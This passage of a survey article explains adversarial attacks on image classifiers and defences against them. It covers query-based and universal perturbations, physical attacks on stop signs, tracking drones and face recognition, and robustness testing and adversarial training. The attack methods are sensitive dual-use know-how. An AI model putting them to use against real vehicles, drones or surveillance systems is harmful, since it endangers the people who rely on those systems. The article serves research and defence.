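P is the probability of the label the attacker wants. If moving the input along a direction uᵢ raises P, that direction gets a positive weight, and if it lowers P, the weight is negative. The average of the weighted directions is a noisy estimate of the gradient, which the attack uses in PGD. The attack was tested on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05, with a random target label for each image.

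| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the model returns only its top label, the attacker starts from a picture that the model gives the target label, such as a photograph of a cat, and gradually moves it towards the original photograph while keeping that label. Because no probability is available, the attacker adds random noise to the picture many times, counts how often the label stays the same, and uses that count instead.

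Hiding the probabilities therefore makes an attack more expensive but does not prevent it. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image filter that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 if the attacker saw all the probabilities and about $6,500 if the attacker saw only labels. They also caused Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, to assign images labels that they had chosen.

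**Searching at random.** Some attacks don't estimate a gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes one that picks a random direction from a fixed set, tries adding it to the image or subtracting it, and keeps the change if it brings the image closer to fooling the model. The code takes fewer than 20 lines.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random changes chosen to suit convolutional networks. Its L∞ attack first divides the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and raises or lowers each colour in each stripe by ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square and sets each colour in it to ε above or below the original values. It keeps the change only if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Nearly every pixel value stays at the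 limit of the allowed change throughout, which is where successful L∞ attacks usually end up.

On ImageNet, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier method of its kind. It is also useful to people with full access to the model, because some defences make a model's gradients useless but leave it vulnerable. This is called gradient masking. It can make PGD fail, so that the model looks robust, but it does not affect a random search like Square Attack. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing defences, includes Square Attack for this reason.

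### One change for many images

The attacks so far compute a new change for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change v that would fool the model on most images. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images. For each image x, if x + v still gets the original label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that alters the label, adds it to v, and projects v back into the budget. It repeats passes through the set until v fools a large enough share of the images.

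"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 training images to compute a single perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, with an L∞ limit of 10 brightness steps. On 50,000 new images, the perturbations changed between 78% and 94% of the predicted labels. These figures slightly overstate the harm, since some of the original predictions were already wrong. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, still changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions.

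Universal perturbations also transferred between networks. One made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels given by each of the other five networks, and one made for ResNet-152 changed between 45% and 51%. An attacker could therefore prepare a single pattern in advance and add it to every picture, without further computation or any queries to the target.

### Are tiny pixel changes a realistic threat?

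Few real attackers have any reason to keep their changes to an image within 8/255. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign, or replace the whole image if they can edit it inside the car's computer. Serban and colleagues note that some researchers consider the claims about security exaggerated, and want authors to specify what a system must protect against before claiming that an attack threatens it.

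This is a fair criticism of papers that present a pixel attack as a danger to traffic. But a small budget is also useful for testing, because the correct label stays clear. At 8/255 a photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so any other label is an error, and testers can count such errors without asking people to relabel the altered images. The case is even stronger for changes smaller than 1/255. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image discards such differences, so they should not change a classifier's answer.

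Large budgets don't have this advantage. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change each value by more than half its range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. They cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which only shows that the attack, a single step of FGSM, was too weak.

Near-invisible changes can also be a practical threat when the attacker supplies the image file. Someone uploading a banned picture controls every pixel and wants people to see the picture while the filter misses it. But the uploader could also add a border, crop the picture or tilt it, and these changes don't have to stay within a small L∞ bound.

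The budget therefore excludes many changes that leave the right answer just as clear, such as small rotations. It also excludes the stickers that attackers put on real objects, which change a few pixels by a large amount. Serban and colleagues describe the choice of measure as an open question. Although failing at 8/255 is a definite fault, a classifier that passes may still mislabel the same photograph rotated by a few degrees.

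## Do adversarial attacks work on physical objects?

Adversarial attacks can work on physical objects, but an attack that works on a research model often fails on a finished product. Researchers have fooled image classifiers with printed photographs, stickers and a plastic turtle, and have drawn commercial drones towards a patterned umbrella. But in the first large test on commercial cars, 28 of 30 attacks on road signs had no effect.

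An attacker who alters a physical object cannot control every pixel of the resulting image, as someone editing an image file can. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulties: the camera's distance and angle vary, as do the light and the weather, the attacker cannot control the background, the camera may not record faint changes, and printers do not reproduce colours exactly. Physical attacks therefore usually need much larger changes than digital ones, as *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains.

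### Printed photographs

To test whether ordinary digital attacks still work on printed images, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3. They did not adapt the attacks to withstand printing or photography. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 16 brightness steps, with about 100 images per attack. Accuracy on photographs of prints of unaltered images was between 71% and 80%.

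| Attack | Accuracy on the image file | Accuracy on a photograph of the print |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (a single step) | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Repeated steps | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The attack that was most effective on image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. Further tests on image files support this. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful FGSM attacks, while blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of those made with repeated steps.

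These photographs were easy cases, taken indoors with the camera pointing almost straight at the page. An attacker can also do better by accounting for the effects of printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images, but computed the loss from the model's predictions on photographs of the prints. Accuracy often fell to zero with budgets of only 2 to 16 steps.

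### Averaging over many views

Photographing prints during the attack is slow, and it covers only the views that someone has photographed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, simulated the views instead. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for one altered object x′ that works well on average:

maximise over x′:  E over t ~ T of [ log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

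The variable t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in lighting, drawn from a chosen range T. The distance d measures how different the altered object looks from the original under that transformation, and λ sets the penalty for visible changes.

Suppose one pattern raises the score of the attacker's label by 10 when viewed from straight ahead but lowers it by 6 from the side, while another raises it by 3 from both. An attack computed only from straight ahead would produce the first pattern. EOT would produce the second, because its average gain over the two views is 3 instead of 2.

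At each step, the algorithm samples a batch of random views, averages their gradients and changes the object slightly, as in PGD. For a solid object, a graphics program renders each view. Each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, so the algorithm can compute how to change those colours.

Athalye and colleagues used this method to 3D-print a turtle that the classifier Inception v3 would label "rifle" and a baseball that it would label "espresso". They had full access to the classifier. They allowed for any rotation, for light from half to twice its normal strength, and for errors in the printer's colours. They photographed each object 100 times from different viewpoints.

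| Object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it did not label the altered turtle "rifle", it often chose something related, such as "revolver" or "holster".

EOT does not guarantee that an attack will work from views outside the range T, and a wider range generally requires a more visible change. If the range is too wide, there may be no solution.

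### Patches and stickers

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can use a small, bright patch. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) applied EOT to a printed sticker, averaging over different background images as well as positions, sizes and angles, so the sticker works in scenes the attacker has never seen. In the paper's demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

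The patch fooled classifiers far more often than a same-sized picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues think it works because classifiers must give a single label to a scene with several objects, and so are rewarded for picking out the most prominent one. The patch was less effective against a phone app they had not designed it for, where it had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture.

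Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, arranged to look like graffiti. Their method averages over real photographs of the sign as well as simulated changes, because simulations may miss some physical effects. A mask confines the changes to chosen parts of the sign, and a penalty discourages colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The classifier read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 test positions, up to 12 metres away. In video from a car driving towards the sign, it did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

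These figures come from favourable conditions. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves, had full access to it, and cropped the sign from each image by hand. With looser, partly random cropping, the success rate was about 70%. A car must also use an object detector to locate the sign before classifying it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an early dispute in which other researchers showed that the stickers did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of their method later did.

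The choice of classifier also matters. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, found that the networks used in most papers on sign attacks are unusually easy to fool. They printed altered stop signs and moved a camera towards them. Subtle changes succeeded in every frame against the small network that Eykholt and colleagues had used, which was trained on US signs, but in only 1.7% of frames against the same design trained on German signs. They never succeeded against another design, whichever country's signs it was trained on.

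### A fooled detector and a car that still stops

Even if a detector misses a sign in most frames, the car may still stop. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed printed attack signs beside a real road and measured how often detectors found them at each distance. They then used those rates in a simulated car with the usual software for tracking objects, planning and braking. The car never ran the stop sign in tests of five pairings of an attack with a detector, at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed.

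The tracker, which combines detections from successive frames, always registered the sign before the car needed to brake. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to stop. The detector still recognised one of the attacked signs in 90% of frames taken from 15 to 20 metres away.

The best attack in that study had a success rate of 71% against its detector, but an unaltered sign would score 66% by the same calculation. The rate is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector detected no signs even without an attack.

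The study also found that the share of runs in which the car broke the rule rose by around 70 percentage points when the attack's design accounted for the car's braking distance and the sign's apparent size at each distance. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the earlier failures in calling for tests on real hardware with the whole control system running.

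### The test on commercial cars

The same research group then tested four commercially available car models from leading brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. To protect the manufacturers, they list five candidates without identifying which four they tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

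They tried to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed the altered signs to fool two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They used three published attacks: RP2 (the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues) and the later SIB and FTE. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three. Their versions matched or beat the original success rates, except for a three-point shortfall on RP2.

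Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, with one car doing both. Combining these five functions with three attacks and two public detectors gave 30 combinations. Each car drove past each sign three times on an empty rooftop car park, in bright sun and at 5 miles per hour. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Success on commercial cars |
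|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 combinations |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The two successful combinations both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car, and each worked in all three runs. That function was therefore more vulnerable than the research models were. No attack worked on the same car's speed-limit function. FTE had the best record in its original paper, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four models here.

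Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the US cars sold with sign recognition in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands.

### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues propose that part of the explanation is a design they call spatial memorisation. Once a car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed it. To test for this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to 60 seconds and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four car models still had the sign in memory every time. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for under three seconds.

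With this memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every sighting, because a single detection is enough for the car to store it. An attacker who wants to create a false sign needs only one success. If the success rates at k independent sightings are f₁ to f_k, the overall rates are:

hiding a real sign:  f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k

creating a false sign:  1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_k)

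Suppose the car has 20 sightings on its approach. An attack that hides a sign with 90% success at each sighting has a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of hiding it at all 20. An attack that creates a false sign with 10% success at each sighting has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of succeeding at least once. The last column shows what would happen if the car stored a sign only after detecting it at least five times.

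| Attack | Success at each sighting | Overall, if one detection is enough | Overall, if the car needs five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real sign | 90% | 12% | 96% |
| Creating a false sign | 10% | 88% | 4% |

A system's failure rate can therefore be much lower or much higher than that of the model inside it. Requiring more detections protects against false signs but makes real ones easier to hide, so changing the required number alone cannot fix both problems.

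Successive video frames look alike, so real sightings are not independent. If the detector gave the same answer throughout an approach, the overall rates would stay at 90% and 10%. Wang and colleagues allow for this roughly by counting one sighting per period t, the time the car needs to memorise a sign. A sign visible from d metres, at speed v, then gives d/(vt) sightings. At 30 metres and 30 miles per hour, that is about 2 sightings if t is one second and 45 if t is a twentieth of a second. A hiding attack that succeeds at each sighting 90% of the time would succeed overall 79% of the time with the longer t and under 1% with the shorter. Their experiments showed only that t is at most a second, so they averaged over this range.

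On this measure, the success rate of RP2 fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even with full access to the detector. It was least successful between 5 and 10 metres, where it hid the sign in only 10% of frames. SIB has one version that hides real signs and another that makes false ones appear. Frame by frame, with full access, the hiding version was about three times as successful as the appearing one. After the adjustment for memory, the appearing version was more successful, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. The figures for false signs are calculated, because the tests on commercial cars covered only hiding.

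Memory cannot fully explain those results, because one car showed no such memory for stop signs and still resisted every attack, while the only car that any attack fooled did have it. Wang and colleagues call memory "one potential major factor". Another likely cause is that the attacks transferred poorly from the public detectors to the cars' own software. The slow speed may also have helped. At 5 miles per hour a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with under 4 seconds at 30, so it had far more time to detect a sign that an attack hid only some of the time.

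### Drones, hijacked routes and faces

Small errors can compound in a system that acts on each new image. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacks drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around its target and keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. The target opens an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the tracking software shrink the box, so the drone flies closer, as if the person had moved away. If the box shrinks by half, the drone halves its distance. The camera then captures more detail, and a second, finer part of the pattern can shrink the box again.

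When the attacker had full access to the tracking software, this layered pattern brought the drone within half a metre in every test, from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres. For safety, an operator carried the drone forward by hand until the box regained its original size, so these tests only approximate flight. A simpler pattern without the finer detail never brought the drone within half a metre.

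Xie and colleagues also attacked three commercial drones in flight, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1, and captured or crashed them without access to their software. This success is surprising because patterns made for one research tracker worked poorly on others, scoring 18.2% on average at best. Transfer rates between research models also didn't predict the results for road signs, where attacks transferred well between research models but failed on real cars.

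An attacker can also respond to what the victim does. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a car drives in front of a self-driving car and displays patterns that steer the victim. The attacking car monitors the victim's position and changes the pattern in response, while keeping both cars within the traffic rules. In simulation, this led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. *Beyond Crash* also reports a trial on a small model car, but a full-size vehicle on a real road would be a much harder test.

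Face recognition is often an easier target because the person stands close to the camera, in fairly steady light. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch that worked in real video and fooled a model it was not designed for. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion, to place a reflected image between the face and the camera. The attack had a high success rate against five open-source models and evaded software meant to detect blended or fake faces. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) notes that earlier studies rarely included commercial cameras. Its attack displayed patterns on a phone screen to stop a real camera from recognising the person, without access to the camera's software.

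The number of sightings matters here too. Someone trying to pass as another person at a door that opens after one match can keep trying until a single frame succeeds, but walking past a surveillance camera unrecognised requires fooling it in every frame if one match is enough to raise an alarm.

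## Which defences against adversarial attack have held up?

Adversarial training and certified defences have held up so far. Adversarial training trains a model on attacked inputs, which makes attacks fail more often. Certified defences prove that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer. Most other defences looked strong in the papers that proposed them, then failed when someone designed a better attack. Even the best networks classify only about 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at ε = 8/255, while the best accuracy on unaltered images is close to 100%.

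### Defences that hid the gradient

Gradient masking leaves attacks such as PGD without a useful gradient to follow. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to black (0) or white (1) before the classifier receives it. Pixels of 0.40 and 0.41 both become 0, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. But the weakness remains, because an attacker who raises the pixel from 0.40 to 0.51 changes the classifier's input from 0 to 1. Without the defence, the input would change by only 0.11.

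*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attacks, but without proof, and seven depended on masked gradients. Some used steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others altered the input or the network at random, so the gradient changed each time. A few ran such long computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

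Each problem had a workaround. For a step like rounding, the attacker runs the real defence to get the model's output, but computes the gradient as though the step had left the image unchanged. The pixel in the example then has a slope again, and repeated changes can push it past 0.5. For a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as expectation over transformation does for different views of an object. For a long computation, the attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables to avoid following the gradient back through every step.

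Under these attacks, four of the seven defences had 0% accuracy, two had 5% and 9%, and one kept 55%. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. One, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 8/255. The other kept 15% against perturbations of up to half that size.

Masked gradients also show up in a defence's own test results, and Athalye and colleagues list the signs. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step attack, and a white-box attack at least as well as a black-box one. Random guessing should not find errors that PGD misses. A larger budget should cause more errors, and an unlimited one should always succeed, since the attacker can then replace the whole image. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably not working properly, and the model's accuracy under it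 is weak evidence of robustness.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Researchers responded by testing new defences with adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of how a particular defence works. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included such an attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Twelve of the teams behind these defences confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

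The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down, and the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss nearby. The defence's designers reported 50.0% accuracy at ε = 8/255 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training alone would have achieved.

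Another defence tried to detect attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. It added noise to each input and rejected the input if the network's scores shifted too much. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector relied on peculiarities of existing attacks. PGD tends to produce errors with unusually high confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop close to the boundary between two labels, where noise easily changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that image's. The detector then caught 10% to 17% of attacks, depending on its settings. It caught none once the attack also accounted for the added noise.

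A third defence combined several networks, each trained to answer a different yes-or-no question about the image. Its reported accuracy was nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture the same grey. This was a sign of gradient masking. The code contained logarithms that made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing them and making some standard improvements to the attack lowered accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

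These attacks used existing techniques. The earlier evaluations had usually reused an attack that broke a previous defence without adapting it to the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this adaptation, which makes it hard to compare dozens of defences fairly.

### A standard minimum test

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is a minimum standard for testing defences and requires no tuning. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as correctly classified only if all four fail.

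The first two use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps of 2ε to explore the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then restarts from the best point so far. One version raises the usual loss. The other raises the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

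DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the correct label's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct label has a logit of 10 and the next two labels have 7 and 4, the ratio is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 would make the gradient of the usual loss vanish but would leave the ratio at −0.5.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces another label. The fourth is Square Attack, the random search that needs no gradient. Using different attacks matters because any one of them can fail badly. One network scored 89.48% against the first attack and 0% against the second.

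Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that always give the same answer to the same input. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight, and one model fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, the result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. Adversarially trained models mostly lost only a few points. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and several defences that had been reported as more robust than it turned out to be less robust.

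RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks more than 120 models using AutoAttack. The paper that introduced it, *RobustBench* (2020), sets three rules for entry. A model's gradients must generally be non-zero, it must always give the same output for the same input, and it must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude some defences that might work, but AutoAttack would probably overestimate the robustness of the excluded models.

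Designers can still overfit to a fixed test, even unintentionally, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks. On its CIFAR-10 list, as of April 2026, a model called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its rounding-like step. Another model's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under an adaptive attack.

Testing with PGD alone still overstates robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to rescale its activations. The module raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 58.7%, but under AutoAttack only from 44.3% to 47.3%. In the same comparison, an earlier module called CAS raised accuracy by 0.9 points under PGD but lowered it by 0.9 points under AutoAttack.

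### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the aim of training from a low loss on each image to a low loss on the worst version of each image within the budget:

minimise over θ:  E over (x, y) ~ D of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

For each batch of images, the training program first searches for the worst δ (the inner problem), typically with ten PGD steps of size 2/255. It then holds δ fixed and adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. If PGD found the true worst case, this adjustment would follow the correct gradient for the whole problem, because the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of the loss with δ fixed at its worst value. If the attack is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks.

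TRADES, a variant that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

L = ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is a penalty equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move under attack. If there are two labels, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, the ordinary loss is about 0.11 and the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 5, the penalty is about 1.1, so the total loss mostly penalises instability under attack.

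Searching for δ with ten PGD steps makes each round of training take about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Robust networks also benefit from being larger and training on more data, which multiplies the compute again.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

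Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and in some problems this is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues proved this in 2018 with an example like this one. A classifier must predict a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 faint features each have a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single faint feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

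An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every faint feature until its mean is −0.03 times the label. The average of these features then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can't change the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. In this example, any classifier that is 99.9% accurate on clean data is at most 1.9% accurate under attack.

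Real images may contain both kinds of feature, but the example doesn't show how much accuracy a model must lose on photographs to become robust. A shortage of training data explains much of the loss on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of real and diffusion-generated images. With real images alone, it scored 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. When nine-tenths of the images were generated, it scored 94.4% and 73.8%.

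The weight β in TRADES is supposed to trade clean accuracy for robustness. In a separate test by Wu and colleagues, it did so only over a narrow range:

| β | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.22% | 95.21% |
| 3 | 71.31% | 94.35% |
| 4 | 71.06% | 94.07% |
| 5 | 70.98% | 93.39% |
| 6 | 70.69% | 93.07% |

Raising β from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 0.86 points and raised robustness by 0.09 points, a gain that may be due to chance. Both scores fell when β was raised above 3. The best β also depends on the network. In earlier work, the best value was 5 for WideResNet, the convolutional design that most robust CIFAR-10 models use.

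### When cheap training collapses

Adversarial training takes much less compute when one step of FGSM replaces the ten PGD steps, but partway through, the network may stop resisting PGD without warning while still resisting FGSM. This failure is known as catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded that accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, a single pass through the training data.

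Pan repeated the run and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Robustness collapsed because the network's weights had drifted in a way that barely affected the training loss. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust setting to a collapsed one, the loss changed by at most 7.5% while robustness fell by about 70% or more. Training therefore had almost no gradient to push the weights back. The result was gradient masking. Accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86%, but a ten-step attack still broke the network.

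*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern, in which a network trained with FGSM can withstand a large step but fail on a smaller one. FGSM always moves the input the same distance during training, so a network can reduce its loss by classifying correctly at that distance but not at shorter ones. One collapsed network remained accurate when FGSM moved each pixel by 6/255 but failed at 2/255. PGD takes small steps, so it can find the shorter perturbations that fool the network.

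The two papers propose different remedies. Pan keeps a running average of the weights, which drifts much more slowly than the weights themselves, and resets the network to it whenever robustness on a held-out set drops sharply. The resets failed with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. They worked with a stronger single-step method that also penalises differences between the clean and attacked outputs. Resets reduced the share of that method's CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to none, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% with them. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, the method with resets slightly beat a multi-step method while using about half the computation.

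Teymourian and colleagues instead vary the step size at random, up to a limit that shrinks when the loss becomes more curved. They also compare the directions of two gradients that training already computes. In one run, these directions began to diverge about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD did, which could leave time to adjust the training.

### How far can more computing power go?

Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether larger networks and more data could solve the CIFAR-10 problem at ε = 8/255. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images each. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data:

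L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, the loss that scale alone can't remove. In the fit, B and E could also vary with how closely the generated images resembled real ones. E was about 0.56 for one good image generator and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one. The formula also predicted the losses on two sets of generated images left out of the fit.

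The law suggested that network size and data should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous best network was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million parameters. Using more computation, over 10²¹ operations, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

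But when the same curve was extended, predicted accuracy levelled off near 90%, even with perfect generated data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The projection spans roughly nine orders of magnitude and is based on one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could change both the accuracy limit and the computation required. Still, the curve gives good reason to doubt that scale alone will be enough.

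To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified. The people labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. Assuming they would also label correctly the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

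The attack had changed what many of these images showed. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because too few of the four people had recognised the original object. About 39% of the invalid images appeared to show an object of another class, and most people made the same mistake as the network. The others no longer showed anything clear. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

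The human figure is only a rough limit. The three people belonged to the research team, and a larger group might do better or worse. They also misidentified more than a tenth of the clean versions of the same images, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. The attack also targeted the network, not the people. But if even a few hundred of the 10,000 test images no longer match their labels, a network with a perfect score would be misclassifying those images. At 8/255 most attacked photographs still match their labels, as earlier sections assumed, but attacks on a very robust network produce more exceptions because faint patterns no longer change its classification.

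Wu and colleagues' best vision transformer, trained for the equivalent of 10,000 epochs, has since reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench's list did not include this result in April 2026, when its top score was still 73.71%. The table adds it to that list.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
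| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million better generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Larger network, 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer, longer training | 95.76% | 74.97% |

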